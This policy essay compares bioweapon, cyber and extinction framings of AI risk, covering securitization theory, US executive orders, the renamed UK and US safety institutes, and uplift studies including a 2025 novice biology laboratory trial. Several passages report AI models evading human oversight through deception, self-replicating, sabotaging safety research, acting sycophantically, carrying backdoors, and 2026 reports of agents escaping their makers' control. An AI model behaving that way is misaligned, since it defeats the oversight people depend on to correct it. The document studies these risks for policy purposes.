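# Bioweapon, cyber and extinction framings of AI risk in policy

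## Two ways of describing the danger from AI

Governments receive two main kinds of warning about advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The narrow framing is the claim that AI endangers a nation through a specific route, chiefly biological weapons or cyberattack. For example, a model might help someone produce a pathogen or break into the computers that run a power grid. The extinction framing is the claim that AI could kill all humans or permanently end human control of the world. Scientists, company executives and officials have pressed governments on both since 2023, and governments have done more about the narrow one.

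Two texts from 2023 illustrate the framings. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a one-sentence statement on May 30. The statement's signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. On October 30, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which directed US agencies to deal with the most pressing security risks of AI, including those involving biotechnology, cybersecurity and critical infrastructure. Biden also required developers to report on certain powerful models, including those that could make it much easier for a non-expert to produce a biological weapon or could power serious cyberattacks.

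The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, gathered an unusual group of signatories. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both won the Turing Award for computer science, and the heads of three leading AI companies, Sam Altman (OpenAI), Demis Hassabis (Google DeepMind) and Dario Amodei (Anthropic). Professors from Chinese universities also signed, but Meta's leaders did not. The organizers deliberately kept the text short. In a preamble, which DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reproduces in part, they wrote that people can find it difficult to voice concern about the gravest risks, and that they wanted to "open up discussion".

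### How an issue becomes a matter of security

International relations scholars have a theory of what people are doing when they write texts like these. In the 1990s, a group at the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute, led in reputation by Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver, grew uneasy about colleagues who wanted to treat poverty, human rights and the environment as security problems. They thought that calling something a security problem brings in the state and emergency responses that courts and parliaments struggle to restrain. *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), which Buzan and Wæver wrote with Jaap de Wilde, therefore examines how people turn a danger into a security problem, rather than which dangers really are security problems.

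Securitization is the process by which people come to accept an issue as a threat to survival that justifies measures outside normal politics. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) compares terrorism with traffic accidents. Traffic accidents kill many more people each year, yet most societies treat road deaths as ordinary business. Since September 11, 2001, governments have cited terrorism to justify large-scale surveillance, the suspension of civil rights and war. The responses differ because leaders presented terrorism as a threat to survival and enough people agreed.

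The process has four elements. The first is a speaker with standing, usually a minister, a government or another member of an elite whose warnings people take seriously. The second is the referent object, which the speaker says must survive. This is most often the state, but it can be an economy, a religious community or the climate. The third is the audience, the people whose acceptance the speaker needs before exceptional action can follow. Depending on the case, the audience may be the voting public or a few political and military leaders. The fourth is an extraordinary measure, an action outside ordinary rules and procedures that the speaker justifies by pointing to the threat.

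Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde called the speaker's claim, on its own, a securitizing move. Only an audience can turn the move into securitization.

By this standard, the extinction statement is an incomplete move. The speakers had scientific standing, and some ran the companies that build the technology. The referent object was humanity. But the statement specifies no particular measure. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, went a little further in the press release and called for global action with the same level of effort that the world has put into avoiding nuclear war, but he did not say who should do what. It is also unclear whose acceptance would count. The Center cited a poll in which 61 percent of Americans said that AI threatens humanity's future, but Americans are roughly one in 25 of the people whose survival is at issue.

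Biden's order has the elements that the statement lacks, since a president told agencies that answer to him what to do on the nation's behalf, but it lacks the alarm. In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) coded passages by theme in 25 texts on AI from US government bodies, technical organizations and the press, and found two ways of talking about security. Threat language identifies an adversary, stresses urgency and is used to justify secrecy or unconstrained action. Risk language describes conditions that could lead to harm later and is used to justify precautions such as monitoring and safety margins. Risk language predominated in Biden's order, where the leading codes were "risk" (42 percent) and "regulation" (20 percent). Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells still count the order as security talk because Biden presents national security as being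 at stake and gives AI a treatment that lesser risks do not get.

The counts of which themes appear together are more informative than the totals. Passages about an adversary overlapped with militarization 18 times and with regulation once, while passages about catastrophe overlapped with regulation 19 times and never with militarization. In this sample, then, writers tended to associate enemies with military responses and catastrophes with regulation. The sample is small, and its texts range from public statements to Leopold Aschenbrenner's book-length essay *Situational Awareness*, so a single author could account for a good part of any count. Even so, the pattern is a reason not to assume that the most frightening claim will produce the most exceptional response. The extinction statement, for example, is about the death of everyone, but it uses the vocabulary of risk management ("mitigating",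 "risk", "priority").

### Humanity as the thing to protect

Buzan and Wæver (2009), in *Macrosecuritization and security constellations*, proposed the term macrosecuritization for security claims whose referent object, the thing said to be under threat, is larger than a state. The usual example is the Cold War, an overarching conflict that shaped dozens of separate national fears. In the case of AI, the referent object is humanity as a whole.

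Buzan and Wæver also explained why securitization theory had mostly ignored this level. The theory had focused on a middle level of world politics, where states and comparable groups face one another, on the expectation that most of the activity would be there. This was partly because such groups easily construct each other as threats, and partly because a speaker who appeals to something smaller (the individual) or larger (the international system) has trouble finding an audience whose acceptance would settle the matter.

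Both reasons apply fairly well to AI. An American official who warns of a cyberattack by a foreign state can name an enemy, and Congress, federal agencies and voters can accept the warning and fund a response. A scientist who warns on humanity's behalf has no enemy state to name and no world legislature to address. He has to appeal to governments one at a time, and each answers to its own citizens and watches its rivals. Nathan Sears studied past threats to humankind and found that consensus or rivalry among the great powers was central to whether such appeals succeeded, according to his dissertation abstract in the memorial post *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*.

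People can claim that AI endangers both their own country and all of humanity. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found that US technical organizations tended to describe AI as a danger to all of humanity, while government texts described it in more national terms. Security concerns can also lead a government to build AI faster because it fears a rival, and this competition becomes a problem when it undermines the coordination that a shared danger requires.

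Scholars also disagree about whether it is desirable for humanity to become a referent object. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, doubt that the language of national security can simply be applied to the whole planet. In their reading, Wæver's model describes how the concept of security worked in one period, from about 1940 into the Cold War, when institutions of national security replaced ministries of war. Applying the model to the planet may carry over national habits: an "us" and a "them", emergency powers, and a sovereign who decides when to use those powers. Hobson and Corry fear that the result would be "a global security elite" that works through the existing hierarchy of states and passes its own interests off as humanity's. They see the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019) as the most dramatic sign that this could lead to surveillance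 of the entire planet and pre-emptive policing. They add that the idea of "humanity" has historically excluded some people, and that speaking of one species hides how unequally people produce and suffer from extreme risks.

Other critics of the Copenhagen School want more securitization. Some argue that the climate crisis is dire enough to need it, because nothing else will mobilize the resources. This disagreement is mostly about values, and the case of AI will not settle it. But part of Hobson and Corry's argument matters in practice for the extinction framing, because a government that distrusts a speaker's claim to represent humanity has grounds to reject the warning even if it accepts everything the speaker says about AI.

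### Four points of difference

The two framings differ on four separate points, not just in scale, and a speaker can change one point without changing the others.

E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* lists "Security for whom?" among the basic questions to ask about any security claim. Here the answer is a nation in the narrow framing and everyone in the extinction framing. The choice of framing largely determines which institution is responsible for considering the claim. Existing departments with budgets and staff handle threats to the United States, but no particular institution is responsible for threats to humanity.

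The two framings differ in who or what poses the threat. In the narrow framing, the danger comes from people who use AI as a tool, such as a terrorist group, a criminal or a hostile state. In the extinction framing, it comes more often from the AI itself. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that this literature treats AI as a potentially autonomous agent that might seek power and seize control of critical infrastructure or of humanity. This danger is called loss of control, meaning that an AI system acts against its developer's intent in ways the developer cannot stop or correct. The difference matters for policy because most security tools, from sanctions to criminal law, work on people and governments, and it is far from clear what deterring software would involve.

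A biological or cyber attack might kill dozens of people or millions, and a legislator can write a number of deaths into a statute. Extinction would kill everyone, and those who warn of it often also count the people who would otherwise have lived later. Deaths are an imperfect measure of this second danger, because Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which Hobson and Corry quote, also covers the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential. That would include a world in which people live on under machines they cannot overrule, even if the machines had killed no one. Bareis and colleagues point to a problem with comparing extinction to other dangers. Risk analysts usually compare dangers by multiplying the size of each loss by its probability, but the loss from extinction is close to limitless and there are no past cases from which to estimate its probability, so the result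 depends almost entirely on the analyst's guess.

The two ways of describing the danger differ in how soon the harm is expected. Hobson and Corry distinguish in general terms between a threat, which looms and has a direct causal chain to the harm, and a risk, which can be uncertain and distant. Hendrycks made the same division in 2023 when he put malicious use of AI among the immediate risks and said that future systems could endanger human existence. But how soon a harm is expected depends on forecasts. Somebody who expects uncontrollable systems within two years will find the extinction framing urgent, while a cyberattack that requires a model nobody has built yet is still some way off.

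Since the points are independent, they can combine in ways that do not fit the usual division. Most policy documents place biological weapons in the narrow framing, but an engineered pandemic could in principle threaten the species, and Hendrycks treated it as part of the case for the extinction statement. Bova (2023), in *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity*, reports an email in which Hendrycks listed AI-made bioweapons among the pathways to disaster he had in mind. Conversely, loss of control, which many readers would associate with extinction, can be treated as a danger to one country. Biden's order covered models that could evade human control through deception, alongside biological weapons and cyberattacks, and treated this too as a risk to national security and public safety.

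Suppose a new model can guide a novice through the steps of making a dangerous virus. One adviser tells the president that terrorists could use it against American cities and proposes that companies screen orders for synthetic DNA. Another says that such a virus could end the human species and proposes a treaty. Neither has said anything false about the model. The two framings can describe the same technology and differ in how they present the danger.

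Classification depends on the danger that officials named when they acted. The speaker's private motive is a poor guide, because a person who worries mainly about extinction may talk to a senator about anthrax if the senator is more likely to listen to that.

### What a framing gets done

Policy traction means the policy action that a framing leads to. Speeches are easy to find and easy to mistake for policy, so the comparison uses the five-step scale below to separate talk from action. The scale is provisional and is not an established measure in the securitization literature.

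| Step | What it takes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | A leader or senior official repeats the framing in public | Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, echoed the extinction statement before the European Parliament in September 2023 (Bareis and colleagues) |
| Mandated body | A government gives an organization the job of working on the danger | Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 |
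| Testing | Public officials examine actual models for the danger | The British institute and its US counterpart tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024; biological and cyber capabilities were on the list |
| Binding duty | A law or order obliges developers to do something about the danger | California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks |
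| Extraordinary measure | A government acts outside ordinary rules and cites the threat as its reason | Outside AI: large-scale surveillance in the name of counter-terrorism after September 11, 2001 (Critical Legal Thinking) |

The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models is the candidate for the top step in AI. Whether it belongs there depends on how far it departed from ordinary procedure and which danger officials cited to justify it.

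The scale measures how much a government has committed itself, not how much good it has done. A binding duty may be trivial, and the Copenhagen School would expect a fair number of extraordinary measures to be mistakes. Governments can also skip steps, since they can issue an emergency order without first having a testing program.

A failed proposal counts only as speech, however strict its terms, which changes how some of the existing evidence should be read. Bareis and colleagues argue that the story of catastrophic AI is already shaping policy decisions and locking governments in. Their examples include von der Leyen's speech, Bengio's appointment in October 2024 to chair a working group on the European Commission's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and SB 1047, a California bill that the Center for AI Safety helped to draft. The bill would have introduced mandatory safety testing,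 an oversight board and legal liability for large companies. It would have reached the fourth step if it had passed, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Bengio's appointment shows that the Commission valued a prominent advocate of the extinction framing, but not that it acted on the framing. Together, the three examples establish little more than that the extinction framing had a hearing at the highest level by 2024.

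Buzan and Wæver's account of audiences and enemies is one possible explanation for this difference in traction, but the evidence for weapons and hacking may simply have been better, or the remedies cheaper. It is also unclear how narrow action affects the chance of later action on extinction. An agency that learns to test models for help with bioweapons may make such action more likely, because the staff, access and legal powers are already in place. Or it may make it less likely, because officials who have addressed the threats to biosecurity and the power grid conclude that they have dealt with AI.

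## The 2023 US executive order and the renamed safety institutes

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter calling for an immediate six-month pause in the training of AI systems. As Bareis and colleagues recount, the letter asked whether people should "risk loss of control of our civilization". No government adopted the pause. In the five months between the extinction statement and Biden's order, governments mostly made speeches and set up new teams. Britain hired experts for its Frontier AI Taskforce, which, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, spent four months building the first team inside a G7 government that could evaluate frontier models, the most capable general AI models of the time. Biden's order of October 30 was the first of these government responses with legal force.

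### Three dangers in one definition

The order's main duties applied to "dual-use foundation models". Dual-use is the usual term for technology with both civilian and military applications. The definition, printed in the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), has two parts. One concerns how developers build the model: they train it on broad data, mostly without human labels, it has at least tens of billions of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and it works in a wide range of contexts. The other concerns what the model can do. It must perform well, or be easy to modify so that it performs well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. Biden gave three examples:

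- "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling "powerful offensive cyber operations", in which the model finds and exploits software flaws automatically;
- "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

Adding safeguards did not exempt a model from the definition, because safeguards can often be removed. Companies train their models to refuse dangerous tasks, but anyone with a copy of the model can often undo this with further training for a few hundred dollars, as Paul Scharre explained in notes published by his think tank, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2023).

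The third example is loss of control, and the order appears to be the first binding government text to list it beside weapons and hacking. A few days earlier, Britain had published a similar but non-binding list in a discussion paper ahead of its AI summit that November. According to the UK government's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*, the paper sorted the risks into misuse, societal impacts and autonomous systems.

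Biden treated loss of control as one more threat to American security, so an official who found talk of extinction silly could still accept its inclusion in the order. The item may well have come from the same worries that produced the May statement, but nothing in the order confirms this, and the two texts give different reasons for concern.

### Who had to report, and what

A company cannot be sure before training a model whether it will be dangerous. Biden therefore set provisional thresholds based on the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, and told the Secretary of Commerce to replace them with better technical conditions. The general threshold was 10<sup>26</sup> operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as genetic code, it was 10<sup>23</sup>, a thousand times lower. The order does not explain the difference, but the likely reason is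 that a specialized biological model can be relevant to pathogens at a much smaller size than a chatbot.

Owners of large computing clusters also had to report the clusters' locations and computing power. This applied to clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second in one data center. At full theoretical speed, such a cluster would reach the general threshold for a model in under twelve days.

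Companies with models above the thresholds had to report three kinds of information to the government on an ongoing basis. The first was their training plans and how they protected training from sophisticated attackers. The second was who owned and held the model's weights (the trained parameters needed to run a copy) and how the companies protected those weights. The third was the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

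The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, was to write guidance for those tests. Until it did, companies had to disclose any tests they had run on four subjects. Two were biological weapons in the hands of non-state groups and the discovery of exploitable software flaws. The other two, which are closer to loss of control than to any weapon, were a model's use of tools to influence real or virtual events and the possibility that it could replicate itself.

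So all three dangers led to a binding duty, the fourth step on the scale of policy traction. The duty was mild because companies had to disclose their test results but did not have to pass the tests or get a licence.

The order also treated the three dangers unequally outside the definition. Biology had its own threshold. For cyber, Biden relied on a national emergency over foreign hacking, first declared in 2015, to order rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models with potential for malicious cyber activity. Loss of control had no threshold or special power of its own. When Biden told the Department of Energy to build tools for testing models, the minimum list of what to test for included nuclear, biological and chemical threats, critical infrastructure and energy security, but not evasion of human control.

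Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells argue that duties to report training and test results belong to normal politics, since drug makers and aircraft manufacturers face similar ones. They think a government would need to securitize AI before it could register, monitor and control every system above a certain capability. They seem right about the reporting duty. The cloud rule is harder to classify because it rested on a declared emergency, although Biden only told Commerce to propose it.

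### What came back after the revocation

Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office and less than fifteen months after Biden had signed it. Three days later he signed a new order on AI (Federal Register, 2025), in which he called certain existing AI policies barriers to American innovation. The new order committed the country to keeping and extending its "global AI dominance", which Trump justified by the benefits for national security, the economy and people's well-being.

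Some of the old concerns returned in July 2025, when the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*. The plan warned that the most powerful AI systems may soon pose new national security risks, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. It called for the government to test frontier models for these dangers in partnership with their developers, and it supported screening orders for synthetic DNA.

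The plan restored neither the compulsory reports nor the earlier mention of evasion of human control as a risk. The closest it came was a research program on interpretability (working out how a model arrives at its answers), control and robustness. It justified this research largely on the grounds that the armed forces cannot rely on systems they are unable to predict. Someone worried about loss of control would want much of the same research, but the plan presented it as a way to use AI more and did not suggest that a model might work against its makers.

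The list was even shorter a year later. On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which the Congressional Research Service summarizes for legislators in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He ordered a classified process to decide which models count as "covered frontier models" based on their cyber capabilities. Developers may then voluntarily give the government 30 days of access to a new model before they release it to other trusted partners. The Congressional Research Service sees an "apparent shift" from AI safety, such as aligning models with human values, to AI security, such as protecting systems from cyberattack.

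Controllability survived only in a separate memorandum, in which Trump told the national security agencies three days after the June order that any AI they adopt should be reliable, steerable and controllable. This helps protect the agencies from problems with the AI they buy, but places no requirements on companies that sell to other customers.

### The old mandates and the new ones

In 2025, Britain and the United States renamed the institutes they had founded to test advanced AI models. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute on February 14. On June 3, the US Commerce Department announced that its own AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

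Two UK government releases set out the British institute's old and new mandates: the founding announcement of 2023 and *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. For the United States, the best statement of the old mandate is the White House's *Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, a memorandum that Biden issued in October 2024 under his 2023 executive order. In it he told the institute to lead voluntary tests of frontier models for cyber, biological and chemical risks and for "system autonomy". The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* sets out the new mandate.

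| | Britain, February 2025 | United States, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | Chemical and biological weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control, in the minister's speech and letter but not in the press release | Voluntary agreements with developers; unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks; guidelines written with industry |
| Dropped | Bias; misinformation is no longer mentioned | "System autonomy" as a named subject of testing; "safety" in the name |
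| Added | A criminal misuse team with the Home Office, working on crimes such as the making of child sexual abuse images | Comparing American and rival AI; looking for backdoors in rivals' systems; opposing "burdensome" foreign regulation |

### Britain: a narrower announcement than the work

In 2023 the British government had asked its institute to explore "all the risks", from bias and misinformation to "humanity losing control of AI completely", which the announcement called the most unlikely but extreme risk. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the government's founding paper, defined the mission as minimizing surprise "to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI, which made both the nation and humanity referent objects.

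The 2025 press release announcing the institute's new name no longer mentioned humanity. In it, Peter Kyle, the UK technology secretary, promised that the institute would protect British citizens and those of allies from people who would use AI against their institutions and way of life. Reporters who read only the release would have concluded that the institute now dealt with weapons, hackers and criminals.

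The minister's speech of the same day leaves a different impression. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said the institute's scientists wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control. He added that losing control of advanced systems "would be catastrophic" and "must be avoided at all costs". Few ministers have gone further. Yet he had said earlier in the speech that Britain rejects "the doomsayers and the pessimists", even though he repeated much of the doomsayers' warning.

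Ten days later, in *Letter AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) told Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons technology committee, that work on bias would continue elsewhere in his department, for example through a program that funds technical and social remedies for discrimination. He also repeated a warning from the *International AI Safety Report*, an expert review led by Bengio, that danger may come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. In a written statement to Parliament the same day, which Parallel Parliament (2025) reproduces, he called the institute "critical" to dealing with this danger.

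Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. Officials often give such assurances during reorganizations, so the claim needs checking against what the staff did before and after. AISI's *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year*, published before the renaming, gave three examples of what the institute wanted to measure: cyberattacks, models that resist human control, and models that manipulate populations.

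Research continued on all three subjects or closely related ones. AISI's website lists alignment (whether systems behave as intended), control (how people can oversee systems that are somewhat misaligned) and autonomy among its research areas, alongside cyber misuse. The institute is also putting more than £15 million into outside research. In April 2026 it published work on whether models would sabotage AI safety research, and a study from its human influence team on sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. Its publications list includes both, along with tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on cyberattacks.

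The institute's current mission, as stated in AISI's *AI Security Institute*, is to give governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI", and it now also develops and tests mitigations. It has become part of the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. These changes are not a retreat from work on loss of control. Britain dropped the social issues from the old remit, though the sycophancy research suggests that the boundary between what it dropped and what it kept is not strict.

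### The United States: the list and the body behind it

The American statement is more critical of the earlier US approach. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised to free innovators from such standards. In the next sentence, he promised that AI systems would remain secure "to our national security standards". Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece listed by Harvard's Kennedy School, found this somewhat contradictory and described the change as a shift in emphasis from safety to secure innovation.

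Lutnick told the center to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The list is open-ended, so staff can still study loss of control. But the word "demonstrable" matters more, because it favors dangers with a familiar test over dangers that may appear only once systems become more capable. Testers can show that a model finds a software flaw or gives correct laboratory advice. In 2025 it was much harder to show that a model would escape its developer's control, because most of the evidence came from artificial settings.

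The statement mentions hidden misbehavior only in foreign models. The center is to look for "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior" in adversaries' AI systems. Two years earlier, Biden's 2023 definition had treated deception as something any sufficiently capable model might do, including an American one. The change fits a tentative suggestion by Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, who noticed that the threat-centered texts in their sample came mostly from Trump's first term and the risk-centered ones more often from Biden's. They considered their evidence too thin to settle the point.

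On the more generous of two readings, the narrow list kept safety work alive through a change of government. Trump had revoked the order on AI safety on his first day, and he could have closed the institute too. Instead, the testing agreements and the core staff's task continued under a name his officials could defend. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Chris MacKenzie of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation took this view at the time, welcoming "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" and crediting support from both parties, industry and the public. FedScoop, a government technology trade publication, also judged the institute's main role to be "more or less the same".

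The less generous reading is that the mandate no longer covered models that evade oversight, the one concern that no other part of government was already responsible for. The Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security would address cyberattacks and biological threats even if the center did not exist, but no other agency is an obvious choice to study evasion of oversight. The order of June 2026, issued a year after the renaming, supports this reading because it made cyber capability the only criterion for which models the government would ask to see.

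The generous reading fits Britain well, because Kyle still included loss of control when he publicly described the institute's work, and the institute kept publishing about it. The American case is closer to the other reading. Nobody has produced evidence that officials considered closing the center over "system autonomy", though it might not have survived 2025 with that item in its mandate, in which case the narrow list was valuable.

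The narrow list has not protected the center very well either. The center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report from November 2026. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and Arvind Raman, who runs NIST, became acting head, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026). In November the center still had no permanent director. It had also stopped publishing its findings on how safely particular models performed, even though these concerned the dangers that the administration had chosen to keep on the list. Members of Congress had been asking why it stopped since August.

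Control over the center has moved towards the White House. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays a report from October that three of the center's senior officials would work under Trump's science adviser and his national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Critics told the Associated Press that the president's staff could soften or bury findings that embarrass the industry, while others expected the center to gain influence and perhaps money.

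On September 29, 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and within two weeks CAISI had taken its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Researchers use "superintelligence" for a system that outdoes people at every mental task, and most extinction warnings are about such systems. But the new name doesn't mean that the extinction framing had won, because Trump chose the term for its positive associations. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) quotes his order, which praised the term for capturing the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities".

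During 2026, companies and journalists reported several cases of AI agents escaping their makers' control. Lutnick's wording would now allow the center to treat loss of control as a demonstrated risk without changing its mandate. In September, Trump responded by asking the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact. By November, his administration had not explained how it would check whether they complied.

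## AI help with biological weapons: warnings, evidence and policy

Biden in 2023 and Lutnick in 2025 both listed biological weapons among the dangers of AI, although the two administrations agreed on little else about AI. Congress had heard the same warning before Biden's list was published.

### From the Senate in 2023 to the open letter of 2026

On July 25, 2023, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, sorted AI risks by when he expected them. He said bias, privacy and misinformation were already problems. In two to three years, he expected AI to become so good at science that people could misuse it for large-scale destruction, "particularly in the domain of biology". In the long term, he thought highly autonomous systems might become hard to control and could even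 threaten humanity as a whole. He asked the senators to give most of their attention to the medium-term risks.

Amodei's evidence came from a six-month study in which Anthropic and biosecurity experts examined whether AI could supply the specialist knowledge that an attacker cannot find on Google or in textbooks. The systems of 2023 supplied some of it, "incompletely and unreliably". Amodei extrapolated to a "substantial risk" that systems two or three years later would supply all of it unless developers added safeguards. He described the study only in outline and offered senators a private briefing, which was prudent given the subject but left outside scientists unable to check the claim. Jason Matheny, the head of the research institute RAND, had already mentioned similar concerns in the Senate in March.

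Amodei told the senators that he had signed the extinction statement two months earlier. He did not ask them to act on it directly, because long-term risks were abstract and distant, which made them hard to approach through policy. He suggested that it might be best to begin with nearer dangers that "serve as practice for them". Bloomberg News' *Anthropic's Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023) quotes his spoken testimony that medium-term risks had the most "alarming combination of imminence and severity". Democrats and Republicans both expressed alarm. TRT World's *US senators alarmed over bioweapons risk by AI* (2023) covered their reaction under a headline that added human extinction, although Amodei had treated bioweapons and extinction as separate dangers.

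By 2026 the warning had far more supporters and came with a smaller request. Scientists, technology executives and former officials published an open letter late on June 3, according to GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*, named Amodei, Altman and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI as signatories. The Foundation for American Innovation, one of the organizers, printed the text and the full list of signatories in *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The list also includes Hassabis; Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, whose leaders had not signed the extinction statement; Sayash Kapoor, co-author of the skeptical book *AI Snake Oil*; and the heads of several companies that make synthetic DNA.

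The signatories of the 2026 letter wanted a law requiring companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, and for the machines that produce them, and to keep records of what they sell. They asked nothing of AI companies in it, although Amodei had called in 2023 for compulsory tests of AI models and accepted that strict standards might slow AI development substantially.

The letter is also more careful about the danger than some of the press coverage was. Mint's *AI is making bioweapons easier to design* says the executives cited evidence that AI is already eroding the old barriers to biological weapons. The signatories wrote that there was a "real possibility" that it will, and called the evidence about present-day threats "genuinely mixed". Amodei's two-to-three-year forecast fell due between July 2025 and July 2026, and the letter he signed around then still placed the danger in the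 future.

### How researchers measure uplift

Uplift is the added ability an AI system gives a person to cause harm, compared with other available tools. A chatbot that repeats what a search engine would have found gives no uplift, even if its answer looks alarming.

To measure uplift, researchers randomly divide volunteers into two groups and give both the same task. One group can use AI, and the other has only the internet. Judges score the results, ideally without knowing who had which tools. Researchers often summarize the results with the risk ratio, which is the AI group's success rate divided by the other group's. A ratio of 1 means AI made no difference, and a ratio of 2 means people with AI succeeded twice as often.

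Sometimes the difference between the groups is so small that chance could easily have produced it. This null result does not prove that AI does not help, though readers often take it that way. If hardly anyone in either group succeeds, researchers cannot distinguish a useless tool from a fairly useful one. Such a study has low statistical power, which is the probability of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Even a high-powered study provides evidence only about the models, people and tasks that the researchers chose.

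The first well-known studies comparing people with and without AI help tested only written work. In January 2024, Mouton, Lucas and Guest at RAND reported that teams with a chatbot did not write significantly more workable attack plans than teams with the internet alone. That month, Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that, among 100 biologists and students answering written questions, those with GPT-4 scored slightly higher, but chance could again explain the difference. Both studies now have limited relevance because they used much weaker models than today's and neither tested laboratory work.

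### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory test of whether AI helps novices carry out biology tasks. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked without guidance on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Seventy-seven participants could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers (filters that detect dangerous requests) that companies can place around them. The other 76 could use the internet but not AI. The main outcome, registered in advance, was how many people in each group completed the three core tasks.

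Four people in the AI group did so (5.2 percent), compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent). The risk ratio was 0.79 (95 percent confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the data are compatible with AI making novices anywhere from about a quarter to more than two and a half times as likely to succeed.

The interval is wide because the work was much harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it, while subject experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12 and 27 percent. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

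The more detailed measures mostly favored the AI group. It had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, although none of the differences was statistically significant across all participants. The clearest gap was in growing cells, a basic laboratory skill, where 68.8 percent succeeded with AI and 55.3 percent without it. The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner, and its advantage on the task was statistically significant among people who attended nearly every session. Hong and colleagues also tracked 22 intermediate steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

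After the trial, the researchers pooled the five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval includes 1, meaning no effect, although the estimated probability that AI helps is about 85 percent. Because the researchers turned to this analysis only when so few people finished, it deserves less weight than the main outcome. It is most useful as an upper limit, since it suggests that under these conditions AI probably did not multiply a beginner's chances on a typical task by more than about 2.6.

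Between the second week and the eighth, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, and participants who used AI more heavily did no better at growing cells. Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners may be unable to recognize a wrong answer or think of the right follow-up question, and that video may teach manual skills better than text.

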